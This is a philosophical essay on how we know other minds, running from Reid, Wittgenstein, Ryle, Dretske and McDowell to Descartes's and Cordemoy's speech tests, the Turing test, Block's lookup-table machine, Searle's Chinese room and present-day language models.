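In 1984 Robert Pargetter proposed to leave the observer's own case out of the evidence. Physicists believe in electrons because electrons explain what they observe. Pargetter thought that we have the same sort of reason to believe in other people's mental states, because these inner states explain behaviour better than anything else does. His argument does not generalise from one case, and it can apply to animals or to people who behave very differently from the observer.

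The argument depends on how bad the alternatives are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Pargetter considers three and finds them all implausible:

- God is working other people like puppets.
- I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes.
- Other people have mental states, but of an entirely different nature from mine.

The puppet hypothesis can account for any behaviour, which is a weakness because it gives no reason to expect the woman to ask for cold water rather than a hat after a burn. To predict what she does, we have to add that God moves her exactly as if she were in pain, and then the prediction depends on the idea of her pain. An occasionalist who already believes that God moves everything would be less troubled by this, but he would still have to explain why God gave feelings to only one of the bodies he moves.

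If I am unique, some difference between me and everyone else must explain why. My parents, body and behaviour all seem ordinary. But this reply compares other people with me, so Pargetter can't use it without relying on the evidence he hoped to avoid.

The idea that other people's mental states differ in nature from mine is harder to dismiss. Andrew Melnyk developed a related objection to Pargetter in 1994. Suppose we explain the woman's cry by an inner state that burns produce and that makes people cry out and avoid hot wax. This is a good explanation, but it leaves open whether the state hurts, because a state with the same causes and effects that felt like nothing, or like an itch, would explain the cry equally well. I know only from my own case that such a state hurts. Melnyk concluded that the best explanation of behaviour must draw on one's own case, and that a full answer to the problem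 may have to combine several approaches.

Functionalists hold, roughly, that pain is whatever state has these causes and effects, which would leave nothing further to explain. Hyslop objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody can use such a theory to prove that other people have minds, because a theory of minds in general has to be true of other people's minds as well as the theorist's own, and the theorist would first need to know that it is.

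Melnyk's objection is much weaker against the three attributes that al-Ghazali inferred. The woman's ability to write is a capacity, which need not resemble any feeling, and the same is largely true of her knowledge of French. Al-Ghazali used the observer's own experience of a tremor to explain what power is, but an observer who had never trembled could still learn from her letters that she was able to write them.

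### A line of writing and three explanations

Philosophers of science often compare explanations by how probable each would make the evidence. This probability is called the explanation's likelihood. If one explanation makes the evidence ten times as probable as another does, the evidence favours it by ten to one. The probability that an explanation is true also depends on how plausible it was beforehand.

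Suppose the line "The boat leaves on Thursday" came about in one of three ways. Someone may have put down letters and spaces at random. The woman may have copied it from another page without being able to read. Or she may have written it herself and understood it.

Chance, as before, would produce these 27 characters about twice in 10<sup>39</sup> attempts. If a writer who understands English could have written any of a billion sentences, all equally probable, the probability that she would write this one is 1 in a billion. The line is then about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> times more probable if she wrote it than if chance produced it. The billion is a guess, but even with a billion billion possible sentences, the ratio would still be about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

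The copyist explains the line almost as well as the writer does. Somebody had to compose the page she copied from, and if that person was an ordinary writer of English, the probability that it contained this line was also 1 in a billion. If she copies each character correctly 99 times out of 100, she will get all 27 right about 76 per cent of the time. The line therefore favours the writer over the copyist by only about 1.3 to one, and this advantage disappears if the writer is just as prone to slips.

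The copyist's line is still good evidence that somebody understood it, though that person may not be the copyist and may be somewhere else. Dharmakirti pointed out that an action and the intention behind it can start in different places, as when a person throws a stone and the stone flies. Henkel applies this to a parrot, whose words come from the mind of whoever first spoke them.

The watcher may also think that such copyists are rare. If they produce one letter in a hundred, the odds are 99 to 1 for the writer before he looks at the page, and the line raises them to about 130 to 1. Nearly all of his confidence then comes from what he already believed about people who write letters. He can reasonably rely on that belief when he wants to know about this woman in particular, but it can't answer a solipsist, who will ask how he found out that any of those people understood their letters.

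A test that gives the woman no finished answer to copy would separate the writer from the copyist much better than a second line would. The watcher could lay out seven cards, each naming a day, tell her that the boat will now leave a day later, and ask her to cover the word that is now wrong with the correct card. If she understands speech but can't read and has to guess, she has a 1 in 7 chance of choosing the right card and a 1 in 5 chance of choosing the right word, or 1 in 35 for both. If she can read, she might succeed 95 per cent of the time. One success is therefore about 33 times as likely if she can read, and success in two tests with different days is about 1,100 times as likely.

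A doubter could now propose that the woman is an automaton that understands nothing but passes every test a reader would pass. He has designed this explanation to make each result exactly as probable as the ordinary one does, so the likelihood ratio stays at one to one however many cards she places. Likelihoods can help with the thin problem, where the rival explanations predict different behaviour, but to reject the automaton the watcher needs some other reason, such as an analogy with his own case or the needless complication of supposing that she differs from him.

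### Belief in God and belief in other minds

Even if this further reason is never quite conclusive, we might still think it rational to believe in other minds. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, used this thought to defend belief in God in *God and Other Minds* (1967). He found that none of the traditional proofs of God's existence succeeded, but he found no good argument against God's existence either. He thought the best argument for other minds, the one from analogy, had much the same fault as the argument that the world's order shows that it had a designer. Order might support the belief that there was some designer, but not that there was only one or that he was all-powerful. Plantinga thought that the evidence from one's own case likewise supports only part of what we believe about other people. He concluded that if belief in other minds is rational, which he took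 as obvious, then so is belief in God.

Belief in God and belief in other minds may not be this similar. Hardly anyone manages to doubt that other people have minds, whereas many people live without believing in God and see nothing they cannot explain. Darwin also supplied a serious rival explanation of the order in living things, while nobody believes the rival view that other people are puppets or automata. And if a belief can be rational even though every argument for it fails, we need some way to exclude the sailor's belief that the storm is angry. Plantinga could correctly reply that there are good arguments against angry storms, but his case would then depend heavily on his claim to have answered the arguments against God's existence.

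Al-Ghazali also compares the inference to God with the inference to other people's minds, but he thinks both succeed. In the Book of Love, he adds that only a man's own movements reveal his mind, whereas everything in the world is evidence of God. Berkeley makes the same comparison in the *Principles* and concludes that God's existence is more evident than that of other people because the works of nature are far more numerous than human works. Mill agreed at least that the argument from design starts from the relation between human works and human thoughts.

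This makes al-Ghazali's position more vulnerable than Plantinga's. If someone shows that a written line does not prove its writer's knowledge, al-Ghazali loses his best illustration of how we know God, whereas Plantinga had already granted that neither argument works. Al-Ghazali's larger body of evidence would not help if the objection is that order can come from something that does not understand it, because a million lines from the copyist are no better evidence that she can read than one line is.

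## The view that other minds are known without inference

Before it is a year old, a baby clings to its nurse when it is in danger and is unhappy when she is displeased. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought a baby could not do this unless it believed the nurse was a thinking being, and he pointed out that babies do not reason. If he was right, people believe in other minds before they have heard any argument from analogy or to the best explanation, and they may not need one.

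### Reid on our fellow men

In "Judgment", the sixth of his *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785; modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2006), Reid lists what he calls first principles, which are beliefs that people hold without proof and must start their proofs from. One of them is that there is life and thought in the people we talk to.

Reid says that the senses cannot supply this belief, because nobody sees or hears intelligence. He doesn't think reasons support it either. A man asked why he believes his friend is alive might give only reasons that apply equally well to a watch or a puppet, and he would still believe it after someone pointed this out.

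This shows how firmly people hold the belief, but they could hold a false belief just as firmly. Reid himself says that children attribute thought to inanimate things until experience corrects them. His better defence is that we have no proof that our senses or our reason can be trusted, since we would have to use our reason to judge the proof. A sceptic who trusts his eyes about the ink on the page therefore needs to explain why he distrusts the equally natural belief that the woman writing has a mind.

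Reid also thinks that we understand angry faces and voices by nature. We can learn that smoke is a sign of fire because we see both, but we never see another person's anger, so experience could not have taught us to connect it with a scowl. He compares this with holding an ivory ball. The sensation in the hand is neither round nor hard, yet it makes us believe we are holding something round and hard.

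A baby has probably never seen its own scowl, so it is unlikely to read the nurse's face by analogy with its own anger. But it could learn that scowls come before rough handling, much as it learns that flames burn, and then shrink from a scowl without any idea of anger. So Reid's evidence about babies shows that they respond to minds very early, but it's weaker evidence that they believe other people have minds.

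### Reid on the marks of design

A second principle of Reid's is very close to al-Ghazali's premise about ordered action. He holds that if something bears the marks of intelligent design, we can be certain that its cause was intelligent and acted on purpose.

Reid does not think anyone reached this principle by reasoning. People who have never studied an argument for it accept it, and philosophers and preachers who defend it only describe how absurd it would be to deny it. Reid quotes John Tillotson, who asks how long twenty thousand blind men would have to wander about England before they all met on Salisbury Plain and fell into ranks. Reid does not object to calculating the odds against chance, but he notes that people had always believed the principle, while the mathematics of probability was little more than a hundred years old.

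He argues that experience could not supply the principle either, because the principle concerns what must be so and we learn from experience only what has been so. He adds that we can learn from experience to connect a sign with the thing it signifies only if we have perceived the two together, and nobody perceives the design in another person's mind.

Reid adds that people are conscious only of the mental operations in which they use their talents, not of the talents themselves. A man therefore learns what he can do the same way he learns what others can do, from the effects. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer another person's abilities by analogy with his own, because he has never observed his own knowledge of French alongside the letters he writes in French.

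If Darwin was right about the honeycomb, something can have every appearance of design without a designer, which counts against Reid's claim that the principle is a necessary truth. Reid could answer that the honeycomb's marks of design are only apparent. But then the watcher would have to know how a thing came about before he could tell whether its marks were real, so the principle could not help him find out how it came about.

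Reid also uses the principle against Hume, who had objected that nobody has experience of worlds being made. Reid replies that, by that standard, he has no evidence of his friend's understanding, since he has never seen that either. He adds that anyone who rejects the argument from design to God should, to be consistent, think that he has no evidence of any mind except his own. This doesn't seem to follow, because Reid has already said that belief in other people's minds rests on a separate principle. Someone could keep that principle, reject the one about design, and still believe that other people think, though he might have trouble judging how clever they are.

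Reid accepts that we make inferences about one another, as when we infer a man's wisdom from his conduct. But he denies that we needed an argument, or a series of observations, to learn that conduct is a sign of wisdom.

### Wittgenstein and Malcolm

Wittgenstein questioned whether the mind is a hidden cause of behaviour. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in the 1930s, he distinguishes criteria from symptoms. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus, finding the bacillus is a criterion of angina, because it is part of what they mean by the word. An inflamed throat is a symptom, because somebody had to discover that it goes with the disease.

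Followers of Wittgenstein apply this distinction between criteria and symptoms to other minds. When hot wax falls on the woman's hand and she cries out and asks for cold water, her behaviour is a criterion of pain, while a faster pulse would be a symptom. Someone who saw no reason to connect the cry with pain would have failed to understand the word "pain", rather than missed a discovery about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the link between behaviour and pain is supposed to differ from inductive evidence yet be weaker than logical entailment, since she could cry out without being in pain.

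It is hard to find a position between the two. Wright's *Second Thoughts about Criteria* (1984) lists the features that interpreters usually ascribe to criteria. One is that recognising them can give knowledge that is secure against scepticism, and another is that further information could always undermine the claim. If the watcher might learn tomorrow that the wax was cold, it isn't obvious how his knowledge today can be secure against scepticism.

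Norman Malcolm used the idea of criteria to attack the first step of Mill's argument, in which the watcher learns from his own case what pain is. Malcolm called this step the "fundamental error" and found two objections to it in Wittgenstein.

Suppose the watcher calls a sensation "pain", and a week later calls another sensation by the same name. If nothing outside his own mind bears on whether he has used the word correctly, he can judge only by whether the two sensations seem alike to him. Wittgenstein remarks that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that we can't talk about being right here, so the watcher has not given the word a meaning.

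The second objection is that even if he has the word "pain", it is unclear how he could apply it to anyone else. He can easily imagine the pain in his hand moving to his arm, but he would still be the one feeling it. To think about the woman's pain, he has to imagine a pain he does not feel on the model of one he does, which section 302 of the *Philosophical Investigations* calls "none too easy a thing to do". If Malcolm is right, Mill's argument fails before the question of evidence comes up, because Mill cannot understand his own conclusion.

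Gomes thinks that some well-known versions of this problem depend on a questionable theory of meaning. The watcher finds out about his own pain in one way and about the woman's in another, but it follows that "pain" means two different things only if a word's meaning depends on how we find out whether it applies. P. F. Strawson also argued that we can ascribe pains only to subjects we can identify, which requires them to have bodies. Gomes replies that this is too strict if identifying subjects means picking them out by perception, since he can think that the well-camouflaged ninjas in his garden must be remarkably patient without perceiving them.

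Even if this criticism is correct, Mill's account of how we acquire the idea is unlikely. Children learn the word "pain" from adults who can see when a child is hurt, so the word had public uses before any child applied it to a private feeling. This doesn't prove that nobody could acquire the idea in another way.

### Ryle on intelligent performance

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is mainly about abilities, so it bears more directly on al-Ghazali's example of the writer. Ryle opposed the idea that someone who acts intelligently first performs a hidden act of thinking and then a visible act of the body. On that view, the letter is only a trace of the hidden act.

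Ryle objected that the picture leads to a regress. Suppose the woman writes intelligently only because she first considers the rules of French. She could consider them stupidly, by choosing a rule irrelevant to her sentence. So the considering must be intelligent too. That would require an earlier act of considering, which would require another before it, and she could never start writing.

For Ryle, someone who writes intelligently is exercising an ability, and her writing is intelligent because of how she does it and what else she is ready to do. She notices a wrong ending and corrects it, and she could rewrite the sentence in the past tense. One of Ryle's examples is a clown who trips and tumbles on purpose. His movements may look just like a clumsy man's, but he has rehearsed them and times them to make the spectators laugh. Those who admire his skill are admiring the tumbling itself,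 not a second performance inside his head.

Even so, a single performance does not show that someone has an ability. Ryle also describes a drunk man who happens to make a brilliant chess move. The spectators put it down to luck because most of his other moves break the rules. To judge his skill, they have to consider what he does on other occasions and what he would do if his opponent played differently. They are still making an inference, but it goes from performance to capacity, as when we infer that sugar is soluble because we have seen some of it dissolve. Neither inference treats the capacity as something hidden behind what we observe.

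The regress shows that some intelligent acts are not preceded by an act of thinking. Something hidden, perhaps the state of the woman's brain, could still explain the ability. Ryle's account is also less convincing about thoughts that never lead to action, as when she lies still and composes a letter in her head that she decides not to write.

### Chihara and Fodor's reply

Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued in 1965 that the followers of Wittgenstein had overlooked a possibility. The Wittgensteinian argument assumes that if we can use one thing to tell that another is present, the first must either be a criterion of the second or have been correlated with it in past experience. We can't have correlated pain behaviour with other people's pain, since we never observe their pain separately, so it seems the behaviour must be a criterion.

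Physicists detect an invisible particle from the track it leaves. They accept the connection between the two because it belongs to a theory that, as a whole, is simple and plausible and makes good predictions. This case fits neither description, because the track is not part of what "particle" means, and nobody has observed particles apart from their tracks and found that the two go together.

Chihara and Fodor thought that children learn mental words in a similar way. They agreed with Malcolm that a child does not learn what pain is by looking inward. She learns many connections together, such as that burns cause pain, that pain makes people cry out, and that people who expect pain keep their fingers away from the wax. She uses these connections to explain what people do. They allowed that she may be trained to do this or born with the capacity.

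Their reply also answers Reid, because it shows how experience could support a connection with something nobody perceives. But if pain is only something that explains behaviour, the theory seems to leave out that it hurts, as Melnyk objected to Pargetter. The reply also brings back the hidden causes that Wittgenstein's followers wanted to remove, so the sceptic can ask about them again. Neither problem matters much for the woman's knowledge of French, because the watcher can test it.

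### Two accounts of seeing another mind

If the woman reads a reply to her letter, goes red and throws it across the room, most people would say they could see that she was angry. From the 1960s on, the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that this is literally true. We can see *that* a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat, and that a man is wealthy without seeing his wealth. In the same way, the watcher can see that the woman is angry without seeing her anger.

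Dretske adds a reliability condition. The watcher sees that she is angry only if, in the circumstances, she would not look angry to him unless she was. Her husband may meet this condition when a stranger does not. Dretske thinks we presuppose, rather than know, that she has a mind at all, so his account is an answer to only the thin problem.

John McDowell, a South African philosopher, wants to answer both problems. He rejects the idea that behaviour is mere movement that would be the same with or without a mind. When the woman throws the letter in anger, the watcher sees her expressing her anger. McDowell does not claim that her expression is her anger, but he says it does not "fall short" of it, since she could not express anger she did not have. On his view, what the watcher sees therefore rules out that she feels nothing.

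### The skilled actor

Now suppose the woman is a trained actor. She sometimes complains at the ticket office about a late boat, and one time in ten she is calm and only wants a refund. The clerk can't tell these performances from the times when she is really upset.

If the clerk always believes her, he will be right nine times out of ten, which makes his belief reasonable. But on Dretske's account he probably does not see that she is angry even on the nine occasions when she is, because she might well look angry to him when she isn't. If she could fake anger but never would at a ticket office, he could still see that she was angry. Whether he sees it therefore depends on her habits and scruples, which he may know nothing about. Her husband, who has noticed that she goes quiet when she is really angry, can see that the shouting is an act.

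Dretske accepts that the clerk could know without being able to show that he knows. This may be right as an account of knowledge, but it does not help a clerk deciding whether to pay. He has to find out how often the customer has asked for refunds, and then he is making an inference.

McDowell rejects the usual view of criteria, on which the calm actor satisfies the criteria for anger but her pretence defeats them. According to *McDowell and scepticism about other minds*, a set of course notes, he objects that the clerk would then have the same evidence whether or not she was pretending. Even when she was angry, the clerk would be right only by luck, so he could never know it. On McDowell's view, a pretender only appears to satisfy the criteria. When the actor really is angry, she does satisfy them, and the clerk's experience puts him in touch with her anger.

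The obvious objection is that the clerk cannot tell which experience he is having. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* develops this objection and suggests that McDowell's premises are inconsistent. The sceptic argues that because genuine and deceptive experiences are indistinguishable, neither gives us knowledge. McDowell wants to accept that the experiences are indistinguishable but reject the sceptic's conclusion, and the position he needs to reject it appears to conflict with their being indistinguishable.

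McDowell seems right that an occasional deception does not show that we never know what others feel. But his account gives us no new way to tell whether we are being deceived. To judge particular cases, we need something like Wright's more modest view, on which it is reasonable to say that someone is angry if she satisfies the criteria for anger and we know of nothing that counts against it.

Pretence threatens judgements about feelings and purposes more than judgements about ability. An actor can shout without being angry, but she can't easily hold a conversation in French without knowing the language. She could memorise a few French lines, but she would be found out when somebody asked her a question. Her false anger is also good evidence of skill, because she has to know how angry people behave. Pretending to lack an ability is easier, because she only has to fail. Reid mentions people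 who feign idiocy to escape punishment, and says that they are found out when tested.

### Where al-Ghazali belongs

Al-Ghazali says in the *Names* that we infer what is hidden in a man from his orderly actions. In the *Incoherence* he says that God creates in us the knowledge that another person has power over his movements. For an occasionalist, both statements can be true, even though the second seems to deny the first. If God directly produces every event, God also produces the knowledge that comes at the end of a proof. So even if God creates our knowledge of another person's power, we may still have reached it by reasoning.

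Al-Ghazali is closest to Reid. Both think that the mind is invisible, that we know it from its effects, and that God made us able to do so. Both also use the same principle about order to argue for God. But Reid says that our knowledge that other people have power or thought is part of the human constitution, while al-Ghazali ties it to a regular course of events that God could interrupt. In this respect al-Ghazali resembles Dretske. The visitor can know that a living author moves his own hand as long as hands do not usually move like that without power, even if the visitor can't prove that God is not moving this one.

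Al-Ghazali holds that the senses perceive only the outside of another person's body, so he would have less sympathy with McDowell. He also explains what power is by the difference each of us notices between a tremor and a voluntary movement, so Malcolm would probably accuse him of trying to learn a mental concept from his own case.

### Unfamiliar agents

All these views rely on a background that people normally share, which Wittgenstein called a form of life. People cry out when they are burned, other people comfort them, and children pick up the word "pain" as this happens. They also depend on expressions being mostly honest. If people shouted at random, nobody could see anger in a shout, and a child could not learn what "angry" meant.

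Neither assumption is safe with other species. A chimpanzee that bares its teeth may seem to a visitor to be grinning, but it is often frightened or submitting to a stronger animal. The visitor's impression is just as immediate as his impression of a smiling friend. On Dretske's account, he does not see that the chimpanzee is happy, because it would look happy to him whether or not it was. On McDowell's, he has mistaken an expression of fear for one of pleasure. But both philosophers can say this only because observers learned what the display means by recording when chimpanzees make it and what they do next.

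A keeper who has worked with chimpanzees for years may see that one of them is afraid. She no longer infers it, just as a fluent reader no longer spells out each word. Her perception is direct in McDowell's sense, but she can trust it because she, or somebody who taught her, once checked such judgements against what the animals did. So a judgement that feels immediate may still have needed evidence.

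Wittgenstein said that we can ascribe sensations only to living human beings and to what resembles them or behaves like them. He thought a wriggling fly was enough like us for us to make sense of its being in pain. We have no settled criteria for ascribing pain to a creature that neither wriggles nor cries. We could extend the word to it because of some other likeness, but we would then have to explain why that likeness matters, as defenders of the argument from analogy had to.

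Ryle's account extends better to nonhumans, because we can recognize an ability without reading a facial expression. If an octopus unscrews the lid of a jar to get a crab, then does the same with another kind of jar, we have reason to say that it can open jars, whatever it may feel. We still need to know what it is trying to do and whether it is hungry, since an octopus that ignores the jar may still be able to open it.

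The hardest case for the direct views is an agent that is unlike us but produces our expressions. The octopus doesn't give watchers the false impression that they understand what it feels. But a parrot that has learned to say "I'm so sorry" in a sad voice will seem regretful to anyone who hears it, because listeners respond to the voice as they would to a person's. That response is reliable among people, whose sad voices usually go with sadness, but the parrot learned the voice by copying and need not be sad when it uses it.

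## Machines and the inference from performance to understanding

A listener can find out a parrot that says it is sorry by talking to it further, because it will repeat the phrase whatever it hears. A well-made machine might be harder to detect. In the second of his *Meditations*, Descartes looks out of his window and says that he sees men crossing the street, then asks whether he sees any more than "hats and coats which could conceal automatic machines". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Other Minds*, philosophers quote this passage more than any other of his when they discuss other minds. Descartes wanted to show that he recognises the men by judgement and not by sight alone, and al-Ghazali would have agreed. He did not seriously doubt that they were men. He had already explained, in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), how he would tell a man from a machine.

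### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse*, Descartes imagines machines that look just like human beings. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gives the passage in Massey's translation. His first test for mind is speech. Descartes accepts that a machine could pronounce words, even ones that suit what is happening to it. It might ask what we want if we touch it in one place and cry out that we are hurting it if we touch it in another. But he thinks no machine could arrange its words in enough different ways to answer the meaning of everything people say to it, as even the most stupid human beings can.

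The second test is action. A machine might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others, and its failures would show that it did not act from understanding. Descartes says the same about animals. If an animal's skill came from a mind, the animal would have more mind than we do and would surpass us at everything. He compares animals to a clock, which is made only of wheels and springs but keeps time better than a person can.

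This helps with the bee, whose honeycomb is no evidence that it knows geometry if it can do nothing else that geometry would make possible. But Descartes goes too far when he says that a mind that surpassed ours in one thing would surpass it in everything, since a person can excel at chess and still cook badly.

Descartes argues that no machine could pass either test because reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements to cope with all the situations of life. At the time, "morally impossible" meant too improbable to take seriously, not self-contradictory.

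The weak point in Descartes's argument is the claim that each action needs its own arrangement of parts. A few years after the *Discourse*, Blaise Pascal built a machine that added numbers with wheels. With eight wheels, such a machine can add any two numbers of up to seven digits, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> different sums, and it uses the same wheels and the same rule for all of them. Descartes did not show that rules of this sort could not produce conversation, though he had no reason to expect that they could.

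### Cordemoy on speech

Géraud de Cordemoy, a Parisian lawyer and follower of Descartes, based an inquiry on the speech test. In *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech* (1668), he says he is strongly inclined to believe that the bodies resembling his own have souls, but resolves not to believe it until their actions leave no room for doubt.

He first sets aside everything he thinks his own body does without help from his soul, including eating, sleeping, walking, running away from danger and looking for shade. He is more impressed when people walk towards something that will destroy them, because he knows that his own will can oppose his body in this way. But moths also fly into candles, so this evidence is weaker than he thinks.

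Speech convinces Cordemoy that other people have minds. He imagines an engine with pipes that pronounce words. If its parts are arranged in a fixed order, the same words will always follow the first one, but what people say is hardly ever followed by the same words twice. An echo returns the words it receives, and a parrot repeats words it has heard many times. Cordemoy says that to speak is to utter *other* words, which suit the ones we have heard.

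Cordemoy considers faces and cries poorer evidence, because the body might produce them without a soul and because he can fake them himself. He puts more trust in signs that people have agreed on. He can agree with someone to give a word a new meaning, and only those who took part in the agreement will then understand him. The watcher could agree with the letter-writer that "boat" will mean "doctor" for the afternoon, and see whether she sends for the right thing when somebody falls ill. Cordemoy also finds that other people sometimes intend to deceive him, which he counts as further evidence that they think.

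The parrot and the engine with the settled order would fail the test of using an agreed word. A machine whose replies depend on what was said to it earlier would pass, but Cordemoy doesn't consider such a machine. Present-day chatbots accept an agreed word and usually go on using it as agreed. The test therefore detects an ability that echoes lack, but Cordemoy was wrong to think that only a soul could supply it.

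Cordemoy also shares a difficulty with al-Ghazali. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy* describes him as one of the first to argue that Descartes's philosophy leads to occasionalism. If God causes every movement of the tongue, it is unclear what apt words show about the speaker.

### Turing's test

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, also proposed to judge a machine by its conversation, but he expected that machines would one day do well. He thought that trying to answer "Can machines think?" by studying how people use the words would lead to something like an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with one about a game. In the game, a man and a woman answer written questions from an interrogator, who cannot see them and has to work out which is the woman. The woman tries to help, but writing that she is the woman is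 no use, since the man can write the same. Turing's new question, given in an extract in MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015), is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before if a machine takes the man's place.

One objection was that a machine might write well and yet be aware of nothing. Turing replied that, on this view, we could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that a man thinks only by being that man, which is the solipsist's position. He added that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about this continually.

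This answer is good against a critic who demands certainty about machines but not about people, and weaker against one who asks for ordinary evidence about both. People have bodies and brains like ours, and defenders of the argument from analogy rely on this likeness. Turing's game deliberately hides the body, so the critic can consistently credit the woman with thought on evidence that the machine lacks. Turing's defenders can reply that we would credit a pen-pal we had never seen with thought, but we also know that letters come from people.

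The test also depends on the judge. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words in what the user typed, so a mention of a father might trigger a question about what else came to mind about him. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark. Weizenbaum's secretary knew his work, yet she asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. A suspicious user could expose the program in a few minutes, and it would be odd for a machine's ability to think to depend on how suspicious its users are.

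### A table of every sensible conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block tries to improve the Turing test so that a machine's success cannot be blamed on a poor judge, then argues that a machine with no intelligence could still pass. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This view refers to capacity because a woman who is paralysed, or who pretends to be stupid, may be intelligent although she never gives a sensible reply. It also covers remarks that nobody actually makes, so a machine does not qualify just because its judge asked easy questions.

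Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's side makes sense throughout. To keep that side consistent, they might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only looks up replies in this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

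The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each possible series of remarks, so that the table forms a tree. Block supposes, admittedly at random, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences. If the interrogator may type any of them, the table grows as follows.

| Interrogator's remark | Replies the table must hold for it |
|---|---|
| First | 10<sup>15</sup> |
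| Second | 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Third | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Fifth | 10<sup>75</sup> |
| Sixth | 10<sup>90</sup> |

The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, and the table has more entries than that by the sixth remark. Block allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. The tree would reduce this to about 10<sup>750</sup> replies, because only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply the branches.

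Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. It resembles the copyist who cannot read, except that it has a page to copy for every occasion. The test with the seven cards would expose an ordinary copyist, but this machine would pass because the programmers would have written an answer to that too. It is also the mechanism that Descartes thought too improbable to consider, with a separate arrangement for each thing that anyone might say.

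Block considers the objection that he has merely redefined "intelligent". He replies with the example of a man who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. People who find this out stop admiring his chess without changing what they mean by "intelligent". They already accepted that a performance can mislead them about the performer.

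Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies involves no intelligence. If Martians talked, traded and made films as well as we do, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent merely because their minds used different methods. He admits that he cannot say what richer kind of processing intelligence requires.

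Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by cosmic accident, because it would still only look up its replies. His conclusion therefore does not depend on the replies having come from the programmers.

One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. An obvious candidate for such behaviour is the machine's inability to discuss today's news, since the programmers finished the table before the conversation began. Block answers that an intelligent castaway could not discuss the news either. A castaway could still say whether it was raining, but Block thinks the programmers could deal with this as well. If a robot's eyes send it pictures made of a limited number of black and white dots, it could receive only finitely many series of pictures in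 an hour, and the table could hold an action for each. The table would be even more absurdly large, but the robot would then behave as a person would, leaving only its inner processes to object to.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Many people first object that Block's machine is physically impossible. He replies that it doesn't need to be physically possible. The claim that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to give sensible replies is about what intelligence consists in, so a single conceivable case of the capacity without intelligence refutes it. He also suggests that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, which would leave room for the machine's tapes, but his argument does not depend on this.

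The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding a condition to the definition: the system must give sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. This excludes the table, but Block points out that the condition is about what happens inside the system, so adding it means accepting his main point. He adds that human thinking might also involve such a search, and might succeed only because our problems are short enough.

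So the size of the table does not save the definition, but it does help an observer who wants to know only whether the woman, or the machine, understands what he has just said. He can be sure that nobody has built a table larger than the universe. If a system replies sensibly to six remarks, each of which could have been any of Block's sentences, it is not looking up its replies in a complete table.

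A machine might still have an incomplete table of stored answers. A student who has seen the examination paper in advance needs only ten memorised answers to seem to know the subject. Block also suggests combining a fairly small table with tricks like ELIZA's. Real people misread questions, get bored and change the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do could hide many gaps in its table. The observer should therefore ask for things that nobody is likely to have prepared, and should notice when the machine changes the subject.

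John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) offers a different argument, which does not depend on the machine being simple. Searle imagines himself in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols, which he recognises only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out perfect answers, but he has no idea what any of the symbols mean. Since he does what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

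The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese although he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Block did not accept Searle's conclusion, because he thought that some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent. If Searle is right, no conversation could be evidence that a computer understands it, because he assumes from the start that the computer's answers are perfect. Searle's argument raises the thick problem for machines, whereas Block's table mostly affects the thin one.

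### Language models and the debunking arguments

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next piece of text from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them further, partly on people's judgements of which replies are better. The resulting models can talk about almost anything, which Descartes thought no machine could do. They are not Block's machine, because even a model with ten trillion adjustable numbers would need a hundred times as many to store just one for each of the 10<sup>15</sup> possible first remarks. A model must therefore construct its replies in some way, but that could still fall well short of understanding.

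In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine two common ways of arguing that artificial systems have no minds. Like Turing, they think we should judge machines and people by the same standards. They say that if something seems to have knowledge and aims after a long conversation, we should believe it does until we find a reason not to.

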